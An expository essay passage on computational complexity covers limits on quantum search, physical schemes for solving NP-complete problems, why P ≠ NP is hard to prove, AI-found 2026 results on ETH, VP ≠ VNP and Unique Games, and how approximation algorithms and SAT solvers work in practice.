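Grover's algorithm treats the formula as a black box that can only be used to check whether a given combination works. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that no quantum algorithm can search a black box substantially faster than Grover's. They had the result in 1994, before Grover found his algorithm, which reaches the limit.

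1. Run any quantum algorithm on a black box with no solution, and let it make T tests. A single test can cover all N combinations in superposition, but the squares of their amplitudes always add up to 1.
2. Over T tests, these squares add up to T. At least one of the N combinations therefore receives a total of no more than T/N.
3. Now change the black box so that this combination is the solution. In each test, the change alters the computer's state by at most twice that combination's amplitude.
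4. Quantum mechanics is linear and preserves the distance between states, so later steps can't magnify these differences. They can only add up, and their sum is at most 2T/√N.
5. To tell the two boxes apart reliably, the algorithm needs a total difference that is not much smaller than 1. T must therefore be at least roughly √N.

In *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, Zalka later showed that for any number of tests up to about (π/4)√N, no quantum algorithm is more likely to succeed than Grover's. Zalka also found that quantum search benefits less from extra machines than ordinary search does. A million ordinary computers can divide a search and finish a million times faster than one, but a million quantum computers finish only a thousand times faster than one.

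The theorem applies to black boxes, but a 3-SAT formula is not a black box, because an algorithm can read its conditions. Bennett and colleagues stress that they have not ruled out a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems. Such an algorithm would have to exploit the problem's structure, as Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring does. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) states that there is "little hope and no indication" that NP-complete problems have enough structure for this.

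A smaller improvement on Grover's square-root speedup is easier to imagine. *A measurement-driven quantum algorithm for SAT* (2025) notes that standard complexity assumptions do not rule out a quantum method for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than the square root of the best ordinary running time. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) reports numerical evidence that, on some random formulas, a quantum optimisation method's running time grows more slowly than that of a leading ordinary solver. The running times still appear exponential, and the comparison is with one good solver rather than the best possible one.

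The adiabatic algorithm is another attempt to exploit structure. It puts a quantum system in its lowest-energy state and slowly changes the forces on it until the lowest-energy state encodes the answer to the problem. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in the lowest-energy state. Early simulations suggested that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but they covered problems with at most about 20 variables. Researchers later constructed 3-SAT formulas on which the standard version provably takes exponential time. These formulas have many near-solutions that draw the system away from the true solution.

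### Soap films

In his survey, Aaronson asks whether any other physical process could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. One of the oldest suggestions is to use soap films to solve the Steiner tree problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to connect a set of points with the shortest possible network of lines, which may meet at extra junctions. If someone puts pegs between two glass plates and dips the plates in soapy water, a film forms between the pegs. Surface tension pulls the film towards a shorter length, so according to folklore the film quickly settles into the shortest network. In 2004 two researchers argued from this that P = NP.

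Aaronson used glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap to test whether a soap film would form the shortest network connecting three to seven pegs. With three or four pegs, it usually did. With more, it failed more often, and dipping the same pegs twice could produce different networks. Some films contained triangles, which never occur in a shortest network, and some didn't connect all the pegs. Even with four or five pegs, a film sometimes took about ten seconds to settle.

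The film stops at any shape that no small change would shorten, even if a very different shape would be much shorter. A rock in a mountain crevice stays there for the same reason, although it would have less energy in the valley. Proteins do fold quickly into low-energy shapes, but probably because evolution favoured those that fold reliably. An artificial protein designed to represent a hard 3-SAT formula would have no such history.

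### Analogue machines and fast spaceships

An analogue computer stores a number as a continuous quantity, such as a length or voltage. In 1979 Arnold Schönhage showed that a machine able to do exact arithmetic on real numbers could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. A real number has infinitely many digits, so the machine could pack an exponentially long calculation into one number and complete it in a few steps.

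Physics doesn't provide numbers with unlimited precision. Most physicists think that lengths below the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, have no meaning. A one-metre rod measured to that precision would store only about 116 bits. The limits on how much information fits in a region of space rule out unlimited precision in any other quantity too.

The Planck scale also rules out a machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. In principle, it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds and could solve the halting problem. But after fewer than 150 steps, each further step would have to take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds.

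Relativity would let a traveller start a computer on Earth, fly away at nearly the speed of light, and return after a short trip to find that the computer had been running for ages. At 10^11 tests a second, an exhaustive search of 100 variables takes about 400 billion years. For only one year to pass on board, each kilogram of the spaceship would need about 4 × 10^28 joules, the Sun's entire output for a minute and a half. Each extra variable doubles the energy, so at 140 variables each kilogram would need more than three million years of the Sun's output. Aaronson adds that the fuel tank would become exponentially large, so the fuel at its far end would take exponential time to arrive. Hovering close to a black hole slows time in a similar way, but escaping afterwards takes exponential energy.

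### Altering quantum mechanics and travelling in time

The limit on quantum search depends on the linearity of quantum mechanics, which keeps small differences between states from growing. Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that a slightly nonlinear version of the theory would let a computer separate nearly identical states and so solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Aaronson doubts that their method would survive errors, because the same operation could magnify a tiny error just as fast. Most nonlinear versions would also allow signals to travel faster than light.

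A computer would be more powerful still if it could send a number into its own past through a closed timelike curve, a path through space and time that returns to its starting point. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that this would not create paradoxes, because the number that arrives from the future would have to have the same probability distribution as the number the computer later sends back.

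A short program can exploit this rule. Suppose the combinations of the three-variable formula are numbered from 0 to 7, and the solution is number 6. The program receives a number from the future and tests that combination. If the combination is a solution, the program sends the same number back. Otherwise it sends the next number, with 0 following 7. If a 3 arrived, the program would send back a 4, which is inconsistent. History is consistent only if a 6 arrives. The consistency rule therefore lets the computer find the solution by testing one combination, and the same program would work for a formula with a thousand variables.

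The reasoning is correct, but it requires a closed timelike curve that obeys Deutsch's rule, and nobody has evidence that one exists. Like nonlinear quantum mechanics, such curves would allow faster-than-light signals, and they would violate the uncertainty principle.

### Hardness as a law of physics

Aaronson suggests that the intractability of NP-complete problems might eventually become a principle of physics, like the second law of thermodynamics. Under this principle, for example, no physical procedure could decide within 10^80 seconds, with at least a two-thirds chance of being right, whether an arbitrary graph with 10^8 vertices contains a clique of 10^7 vertices. Physicists who accepted this would have a reason to reject any theory that permits time loops or numbers of unlimited precision.

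The comparison with the second law is imperfect, as Aaronson acknowledges. The second law rests on elementary statistics, whereas a mathematician could overturn the proposed principle just by finding a fast algorithm. Aaronson therefore suggests splitting the principle into a physical claim and a mathematical one. The physical claim is that no device can search a black box exponentially faster than an ordinary computer. Every proposal in the survey for doing so either fails under known physics or depends on physics that nobody has observed. The mathematical claim, which nobody has proved, is that NP-complete problems have no structure that would let an ordinary or quantum computer solve them in polynomial time.

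## How much of the hardness is proved

NP-hardness only compares problems with one another. A few NP-hard problems provably take exponential time, but 3-SAT and thousands of others are a real barrier only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

### Why P ≠ NP is so hard to prove

To prove a problem hard, a mathematician has to show that every fast algorithm fails to solve it, including those nobody has thought of. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But to prove that no fast method exists, one would have to show, among much else, that every efficient neural network fails at such tasks, whatever its weights. This is difficult partly because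 researchers can hardly explain why neural networks succeed at the tasks they do.

Existing proofs fall far short of showing that P ≠ NP. NP is the class of problems that a machine could solve in polynomial time if it always guessed the right evidence for a yes answer and only had to check it. P ≠ NP would mean that an ordinary machine cannot solve all of these problems in polynomial time. In 1983 four researchers proved that some problems take a guessing machine time proportional to the input length n and an ordinary machine longer. According to *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026), later work extended this separation only from n steps to n√(log* n), where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1. The extra factor is only about 2.2 even when n is 2^65536.

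The oldest method for proving hardness is diagonalization, which Turing used for the halting problem. It constructs a problem on which every program gives at least one wrong answer, and it underlies the proof that n-by-n chess takes exponential time. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed why this method can't settle P versus NP on its own. A typical diagonal argument still works if every program can consult the same black box. But P equals NP with some black boxes and not with others, so an argument that holds for every black box can't settle the question.

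In many other attempts, researchers study circuits and look for a feature that all hard functions share and easy ones lack. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a large family of such arguments, which they called natural proofs, would also provide a way to break standard secret codes, so anyone who believes those codes are secure should expect such proofs to fail.

### Whether a proof is near

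Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP because a fast algorithm would have to find a solution hidden in a search space with hardly any structure. Nobody has a good approach to proving it, and Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see a proof, whether by people or by machines. Fortnow compares using language models on the problem to asking a crowd of cavemen to reach the moon.

A reader called Patrick objected in the comments that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months or days, so Fortnow would have to be confident that people could not settle the question in hundreds of years. Patrick's example is the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Proving it meant ruling out every denser arrangement, which must once have looked hopeless, but mathematicians eventually managed it with techniques that did not exist in Kepler's time.

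Fortnow makes a good case that present methods are inadequate, but his case is weaker evidence about how long better methods will take to find, especially since machines may find them. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks nobody can tell whether a proof will come tomorrow or in a year.

### When P = NP would matter

If P = NP, the consequences depend on how fast the algorithm is. Suppose the best algorithm for 3-SAT took n^100 steps on a formula with n variables. That is polynomial, but a formula with 16 variables would need 2.6 × 10^120 steps, more than the observable universe can have performed since the Big Bang. Exhaustive search would need only 65,536 tests. If the best algorithm took n^2 steps instead, a desktop computer performing 10^11 operations a second could solve any formula with a million variables in ten seconds. Fortnow expects a fast algorithm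 to break today's cryptography but also to help solve many hard practical problems, including curing diseases.

A proof might also show that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. Levin noticed in 1973 that this would technically be enough to solve the problems, because one can run all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, and check their outputs. If some program of L bits always finds solutions in polynomial time, this combined search does too, but it takes about 2^L times as long. For a program of only 1,000 bits, the factor is about 10^301.

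P ≠ NP might also matter little, since Fortnow points out that programs could still work well on every case people care about.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would show only that 3-SAT takes longer than any polynomial. To get sharper estimates, researchers made a stronger assumption. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. PPSZ takes about 2^(0.386n) steps, so c can be at most about 0.386. Faster algorithms might lower that exponent, but under ETH they could not bring it below c.

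The strong version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which each condition names k variables instead of three. It is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If SETH is true, exhaustive search is almost the best possible method when the conditions are long enough. SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP. Refuting ETH would therefore refute SETH, but it would not settle P versus NP.

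OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted ETH. Anthropic followed within a day with its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens of output with no human input. Both algorithms count a formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, for every fixed k OpenAI's algorithm takes at most

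2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The O stands for an unstated constant, which multiplies the exponent. The rest of the exponent is n times a fraction, (log log n)/√log n, that shrinks extremely slowly.

| Number of variables n | (log log n)/√log n, with natural logarithms |
|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.71 |
| 10^80 | 0.38 |
| 10^1000 | 0.16 |
| 10^1,000,000 | 0.0097 |

Whatever the unstated constant is, the fraction eventually becomes small enough to bring the running time below 2^(cn) for any fixed c, which is enough to refute ETH.

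Both companies also produced proofs in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, and Szeider checked that its formal statement still expresses a subexponential running time. Other mathematicians soon simplified the argument. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who developed the main ideas themselves and used ChatGPT extensively to explore them.

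### How the algorithms save time

If a formula's 100 variables fell into two groups of 50, and no condition mentioned variables from both, one could count each group's solutions separately and multiply the counts. That would take 2 × 2^50 tests instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split like this, because their conditions link the variables too thoroughly.

OpenAI's main method alters the formula until it splits, then works backwards to the original. Dias and Lima (2026) illustrate this in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* with three variables and two conditions, "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight combinations satisfy both conditions: the four where y is true, and the one where y is false but x and z are true. Both conditions contain y, so the formula does not split.

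With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression a + b − ab equals 1 if "a or b" holds and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the scores of the two conditions, "x or y" and "y or z", and adding up the products over all eight combinations of x, y and z gives the number of solutions, 5. The next step is to replace y in the second condition with the blend (1 − T)y + Tz. At T = 0 the blend is y, so the total is still 5. At T = 1 it is z, and the second condition becomes "z or z", which is the same as "z". The two conditions then share no variables, so the total is the product of their separate counts. "x or y" has three solutions and "z" has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. In general the total is 5 − 2T, a straight line, so its value and slope at T = 1 are enough to recover the 5 at T = 0.

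For a large formula, the total is a polynomial of higher degree. A polynomial of degree d is determined by its values at d + 1 points, or at fewer points if its slope and further rates of change there are also known. No single value of T cuts every link in a hard formula, so the remaining links have to be handled using summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. For each combination of summary values, the algorithm counts the groups separately. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries. Using fewer values of T means calculating more rates of change, which also takes time. Most of the ingenuity goes into keeping all three amounts of work far below 2^n at once.

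Anthropic's algorithm treats the formula as a network of tables and merges groups of them in rounds. In Majdoddin's description, each round squares the number of tables, K, which doubles log K, and divides the exponent by √2. The exponent is therefore proportional to 1/√log K, which is where the √log n comes from.

Strassle and Subercaseaux extended the saving beyond 3-SAT. If a guessing machine solves a problem in t steps, an ordinary machine can solve it in 2^O(t/√log t) steps. They point out that no such general saving is possible when programs can consult a random black box, so the new algorithms must exploit structure that a black-box search cannot use. NP-complete problems have some useful structure, but how much is an open question.

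### Bounds that lost their support

Computer scientists have used two unproved conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), to derive hundreds of conditional lower bounds. Each is a proof that a problem is hard if the conjecture it relies on is true. Fortnow gives three examples.

- Under ETH, finding the largest clique in a graph of n dots takes time exponential in n.
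- Under ETH, finding a clique of k dots takes about n to a power proportional to k, so trying every group of k is close to the best method.
- Under SETH, finding two among n long lists of 0s and 1s that never have a 1 in the same place takes nearly n^2 steps, about as long as comparing every pair.

Without ETH and SETH, these arguments prove nothing. The second and third conclusions may still be true, but the first is false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists the independent set problem, finding dots with no lines between them, among those that can be solved in subexponential time using a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. Swapping the lines and gaps in a graph turns a clique into an independent set, so the clique problem can be solved in subexponential time too.

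Another bound failed less directly. In the cluster editing problem, the task is to turn a graph into separate cliques by adding or removing at most k edges. Cao and Chen had conjectured that some algorithm solves it in time subexponential in k, and others had ruled this out by assuming ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) presents such an algorithm, which builds on the new algorithms for 3-SAT.

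Many problems gain nothing, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Fortnow's examples are the travelling salesman problem, which still takes roughly 2^n steps, and subset sum (choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target), which takes about 2^(n/2). Requiring the chosen dots in a graph to be connected causes the same difficulty. The natural encoding then uses about n log n variables, and dividing that by √log n gives an exponent of about n√log n, which is worse than the n of exhaustive search.

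Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) found in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that most of the bounds survive in a slightly weaker form if one assumes an older conjecture, although a *WIRED* headline described decades of computer science research as "irrelevant". Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the conjecture in 1990, and it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. With ε = 0.01 and a million variables, the exponent would be about 871,000 instead of a million. The new algorithms don't contradict the conjecture, because their exponent, as a fraction of n, shrinks more slowly than that as n grows. Brunner and colleagues also suggest weaker conjectures in case this one fails.

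### Formulas too large to write down

The new algorithms don't help with any formula that a computer could store. Szeider calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's two algorithms stop being plain exhaustive search, and Majdoddin calculated how large it must be before Anthropic's would overtake the best older methods.

| Algorithm | No gain below |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | 2^(10^10) variables |
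| OpenAI, appendix | 2^131071 variables and conditions |
| Anthropic, for formulas with as many conditions as variables | 2^33858 conditions |
| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | 2^420 conditions |
| Anthropic with those improvements, for any 3-SAT formula | about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

The number 2^131071 has 39,457 digits. Even 2^420 exceeds 10^120, the highest estimate of how many bits the observable universe could store. The first of these limits is also only the point at which OpenAI's method begins to do anything new, and a gain may come only at much larger sizes. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the appendix's proof and found that, for formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable, it guarantees an advantage over exhaustive search only when the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits.

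Better algorithms could lower these thresholds, but tuning the current ones won't lower them enough. Majdoddin attributes the size of the thresholds to how slowly the exponent shrinks in this kind of design. A practical version would need an exponent that shrinks in proportion to a power of K, and nobody knows how to build one.

### An unconditional bound for the permanent

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the late 1970s. The result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it applies only to machines whose sole operations are addition and multiplication.

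The determinant and the permanent are both calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, both are sums of n! products, each containing one number from every row and every column. The only difference is that half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign, yet a computer can find the determinant in about n^3 steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n. If a table of 0s and 1s records which workers can do which jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job. Valiant showed that calculating the permanent of such a table is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

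VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that one can compute with polynomially many additions and multiplications, and it includes the determinant. The permanent is a hardest member of a larger class, VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that polynomially many of these operations are not enough to compute the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) steps, where Ω again includes an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, the bound would equal n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). This exponent eventually exceeds any fixed number, so no polynomial number of steps is enough, but it grows slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 2.7 for a table with a million rows and reaches 10 only at 2^1000 rows. OpenAI's bound is slightly lower, and both are far below the 2^n steps of the best known method.

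Both proofs end with a diagonal argument, and Aaronson says this is probably how they avoid the natural-proofs obstacle. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, which mathematicians had developed largely to separate the permanent from the determinant. This supports Patrick's side of the dispute about timing, since specialists' existing approaches were a poor guide to how the proof would work.

P versus NP remains open because a real program can do more than add and multiply, such as examine the individual digits of a number. Fortnow gives an example of how much the two settings can differ. Deciding whether a simple circuit of logic gates ever outputs "true" is NP-complete. The algebraic counterpart is deciding whether a circuit of additions and multiplications computes a polynomial other than zero, and a computer can do this quickly by trying random numbers. A nonzero result settles the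 question, and if repeated trials all give zero, the polynomial is almost certainly zero. The new theorem does not imply even the closest counterpart of VP ≠ VNP for logic gates, which is a weaker claim than the one usually sought on the way to P ≠ NP.

### Trusting a conjectured limit

ETH lasted 27 years, and the main evidence for it was that nobody had found a better kind of algorithm. A few researchers doubted the stronger hypothesis, SETH. In *On the Strong Exponential*, slides from a talk given long before the refutation, Ryan Williams described disbelief in SETH as a minority opinion and credited it with leading to many new ideas. The refutation of ETH was elementary and took only 18 pages, so the long failure to find one was partly due to where people had looked.

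The evidence for P ≠ NP is of the same kind, but P ≠ NP is a much weaker claim, which makes it much harder to refute. Refuting ETH only required an algorithm that divides the exponent by a slowly growing factor, whereas refuting P ≠ NP would require one that reduces the exponent from roughly n to a fixed multiple of log n. For a million variables, the exponent would have to fall from about a million to a multiple of 20. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent when ETH was refuted, and raised it to 96 percent after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

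These arguments make it reasonable to expect that a superintelligence could not solve every NP-hard problem quickly, but they don't prove it. They also rely largely on the failures of human mathematicians, which are weaker evidence about what a much better mathematician could find. If AI systems able to prove the Riemann hypothesis search for a fast 3-SAT algorithm for years and find none, their failure will be stronger evidence than ours.

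## Approximate answers and typical cases

If P ≠ NP, no fast method can find the exact best answer for every input to an NP-hard problem. People who plan deliveries or design chips can usually accept an answer close to the best, and the inputs they meet may be much easier than the worst ones. Theorems set exact limits on how good an answer a fast method can guarantee, but people know mostly from experience how easy real inputs are.

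### Answers close to the best

An algorithm's approximation ratio measures how close its answer is guaranteed to be to the best possible one, whatever the input. Suppose a museum wants to hire as few guards as possible while keeping one at at least one end of every corridor. This is the vertex cover problem: finding the smallest set of dots in a graph that touches every line. It is NP-hard, but a simple algorithm never uses more than twice as many guards as necessary.

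1. Find a corridor with no guard at either end.
2. Post guards at both ends.
3. Repeat until no such corridor is left.

No two corridors found in step 1 share an end, so any arrangement needs a different guard for each of them. If the method finds 50 such corridors, it uses 100 guards, and even the best arrangement needs at least 50. The method can use twice as many guards as necessary. Suppose junctions A, B, C and D lie in a row. If the method starts with the corridor from A to B, it then picks the one from C to D and uses four guards, though guards at B and C would have been enough.

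The Max-Cut problem is to split the dots of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Assigning each dot to a group by coin toss puts half of the lines between the groups on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a much better method. They represent each dot by an arrow that can point in any direction in a space of many dimensions. Each line gets a score of (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the arrows at its ends, so opposite arrows score 1 and parallel arrows score 0. Semidefinite programming can find the arrows with the highest total score in polynomial time. That total is at least the number of lines between the groups in the best split, because a split is the special case in which the arrows use only two opposite directions.

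A random plane through the centre then divides the arrows into two groups. It separates two arrows with probability θ/π. The ratio of this probability to the score is lowest at about 134 degrees, where it is 0.742/0.845, or 0.878. On average, the method therefore cuts at least 87.8 percent as many lines as the best cut does.

Such guarantees can be very hard to improve. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a fast method for the travelling salesman problem whose tours are at most 1.5 times the shortest length, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reports that a 2020 improvement lowered the ratio by 10^-36. On a tour a billion light years long, that is less than the width of an atom. Nathan Klein, who helped discover the improvement, thinks the true limit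 is 4/3.

### How the PCP theorem limits approximation

One false line can ruin an ordinary proof, so a checker has to read all of it. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows how to rewrite any proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen letters, however long the proof is. The checker accepts a correct proof, and if the statement is false, it rejects any supposed proof at least 99 percent of the time. The new form resembles an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information so widely that a mistake shows up almost everywhere.

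The theorem implies that some problems are NP-hard even to approximate.

1. Take a 3-SAT formula and consider a rewritten proof that it has a solution. Treat each letter of this proof as an unknown variable.
2. Each random choice the checker might make leads it to read a few letters, so it amounts to a condition on a few variables. The number of possible choices is only polynomial.
3. If the formula has a solution, some proof passes every check, so all the conditions can hold together. If it has none, at most 1 percent of them can.
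4. A fast algorithm that always satisfied even a fiftieth of the greatest possible number of conditions could tell these cases apart, and so would solve 3-SAT.

Johan Håstad later found an exact limit for equations such as x + y + z = 1, in which every variable is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 counts as 0. Setting the variables by coin toss satisfies half of the equations on average. If all the equations can hold together, a solution can be found quickly with ordinary algebra. But if even 1 percent have to fail, satisfying 51 percent is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no fast method for this problem can guarantee a noticeably better result than tossing coins.

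### Unique Games and the thresholds of 2026

For Max-Cut, these techniques left open whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee a ratio between 0.878 and 0.941. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) traces the attempts to close this gap. A 1998 proof showed that guaranteeing more than 83/84 of the best cut is NP-hard, and a later proof lowered that threshold to 16/17, or about 0.941.

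In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which would settle many such questions. It concerns problems in which each of many people must choose one of k colours. Each rule links two people and, for each colour either might choose, allows exactly one colour for the other. If all the rules can be obeyed together, finding a solution is easy. Choosing one person's colour determines the colours of everyone connected to them, so k attempts are enough for each connected group. If a few rules have to be broken, this method can fail, because following one bad rule can give the wrong colours to everyone after it. The conjecture states that for every ε > 0 there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can be obeyed from cases where at most a fraction ε can.

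*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) describes the best earlier evidence, a proof of the same statement with one half in place of 1 − ε. OpenAI released a proof of the full conjecture on 6 October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that this proof is important because it means that, for a whole range of problems, getting an approximation even slightly better than the one semidefinite programming gives is NP-hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found OpenAI's paper almost unreadable without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness".

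OpenAI also proved the limits for Max-Cut and vertex cover without using the conjecture. Fei and colleagues added a limit for graph colouring, in which dots joined by a line need different colours. They proved that even if three colours are enough for a graph, it is NP-hard to colour it with any fixed number of colours, such as a million.

| Problem | Best guarantee of a fast algorithm | NP-hard to do better than, before October 2026 | NP-hard to do better than, now |
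|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 0.878 of the best cut | 0.941 | 0.878 |
| Vertex cover | 2 times the smallest cover | 1.414 times | 2 times |

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof, and that he and two colleagues then raced to publish a milestone of their own. They developed the mathematics themselves and used ChatGPT for polishing and proofreading.

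The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture comes with a Lean certificate. Fortnow's catalogue of OpenAI's results groups it with the direct proofs for Max-Cut and vertex cover, and marks the whole group as formalized in Lean. The limits in the table would hold even without the direct proofs, because earlier theorems derive both limits from the Unique Games Conjecture.

These limits still depend on P ≠ NP, but no longer on a second conjecture. If P ≠ NP, no machine, however intelligent, will find a fast algorithm for Max-Cut with a better guarantee than the one Goemans and Williamson published in 1995, so humans have already reached the limit. This limit applies only to guarantees that hold for every graph, and an algorithm may do far better than its guarantee on most graphs.

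### Solvers that learn from dead ends

SAT solvers are the clearest example of this difference. Engineers use them to check chips and software, and the formulas can have more than a million variables, too many for any computer to try every combination of values.

The leading solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose a formula includes the conditions "not x or not y or z" and "not x or not y or not z". A solver might go through the following steps.

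1. It guesses that x is true, then guesses values for 20 unrelated variables, then guesses that y is true.
2. The first condition now forces z to be true and the second forces it to be false, so this branch of the search fails.
3. The solver traces the contradiction back to its causes. Only x and y played a part in it.
4. It adds a new condition, "not x or not y", to the formula. It then jumps back past the 20 irrelevant guesses and sets y to false.

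Without the new condition, the solver might run into the same contradiction again for each of the more than a million combinations of the 20 unrelated variables. A solver may learn millions of such conditions from the contradictions it reaches. In a well-structured formula, a few of them can rule out most of the search. SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025) describes a solver that runs many copies of one program in parallel and shares the conditions they learn among them.

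SAtRes (2026), a research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports that the best program on a single processor core in the 2026 SAT Competition solved 276 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. The best solver on 32 cores solved 300 with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and a system with 800 cores solved 301 with a limit of 200 seconds each. The largest system could use 32 times as much processor time on a formula as the single core, but solved only 25 more. Formulas still unsolved after an hour or so tend to be hard enough that extra hardware barely helps, as the exponential worst case would suggest.

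A solver that finds a solution can print it. Showing that no solution exists is harder. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists a rule that a solver must provide a proof when it answers that no solution exists. If the proof checker runs out of time, the formula counts as unsolved.

Some quite small formulas defeat clause learning. One type states that 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes with no two sharing. A child can see by counting that this is impossible, but clause learning can combine conditions only in a limited way, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any refutation of this kind grows exponentially with the number of holes. This is a weakness of the method, and a program that detects that the pigeons are interchangeable can avoid it. The single-core winner in 2026 paired a clause-learning solver, Kissat, with satsuma, a tool that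 looks for such symmetries.

Random formulas have less structure for a solver to exploit. With few conditions per variable, a random 3-SAT formula almost always has many solutions, and with many conditions it almost always has none. The hardest ones lie near the boundary between these cases, at about 4.27 conditions per variable. There, a formula with several hundred variables can be harder to solve than an industrial formula with a million. Formulas for breaking ciphers are also hard, because ciphers are designed to be hard to break.

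AI systems have begun to improve these programs. In 2025 researchers at Nvidia had language-model agents repeatedly rewrite and test the code of existing SAT solvers, and the resulting programs beat the human-designed winners of that year's competition. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works in a similar way, found a rule for packing jobs onto the machines in Google's data centres, which is an NP-hard problem. The rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. Gains like these come from fitting a method more closely to the inputs it is used on, and they do not make the problems any easier in the worst case.

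### How far a tour is from the shortest

For the travelling salesman problem, one can often prove how good an answer is without knowing the best one. A round trip uses two roads at each city, one in and one out. So if we add up the lengths of the two shortest roads at every city and halve the total, no tour can be shorter than the result. More elaborate versions of this argument give much tighter lower bounds.

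William Cook and colleagues used such bounds in 2006 to prove that they had found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip. By 2018 Keld Helsgaun had found a tour of about 7.5 million kilometres through 1,904,711 towns and cities around the world. It is less than 0.05 percent longer than a proven lower bound, so the shortest tour is at most about 3,600 kilometres shorter. The best general guarantee, at almost 1.5 times the shortest tour, would have allowed a tour millions of kilometres too long.

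Results like these have changed how computer scientists treat NP-hardness. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow recalls a cartoon from a classic textbook in which an employee who can't solve a problem tells the boss that all the famous experts have failed too. Fortnow now teaches NP-completeness as "a starting point to try other approaches".

### Proof search as a test

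Approximate answers are less useful in mathematics than in planning deliveries, because a proof that is nearly right does not establish its conclusion. The task in Gödel's letter to von Neumann, deciding whether a statement has a proof within a given length, is NP-complete. "This 3-SAT formula has a solution" is a mathematical statement, and if it is true, the solution is a short proof of it. A method that quickly found every short proof would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

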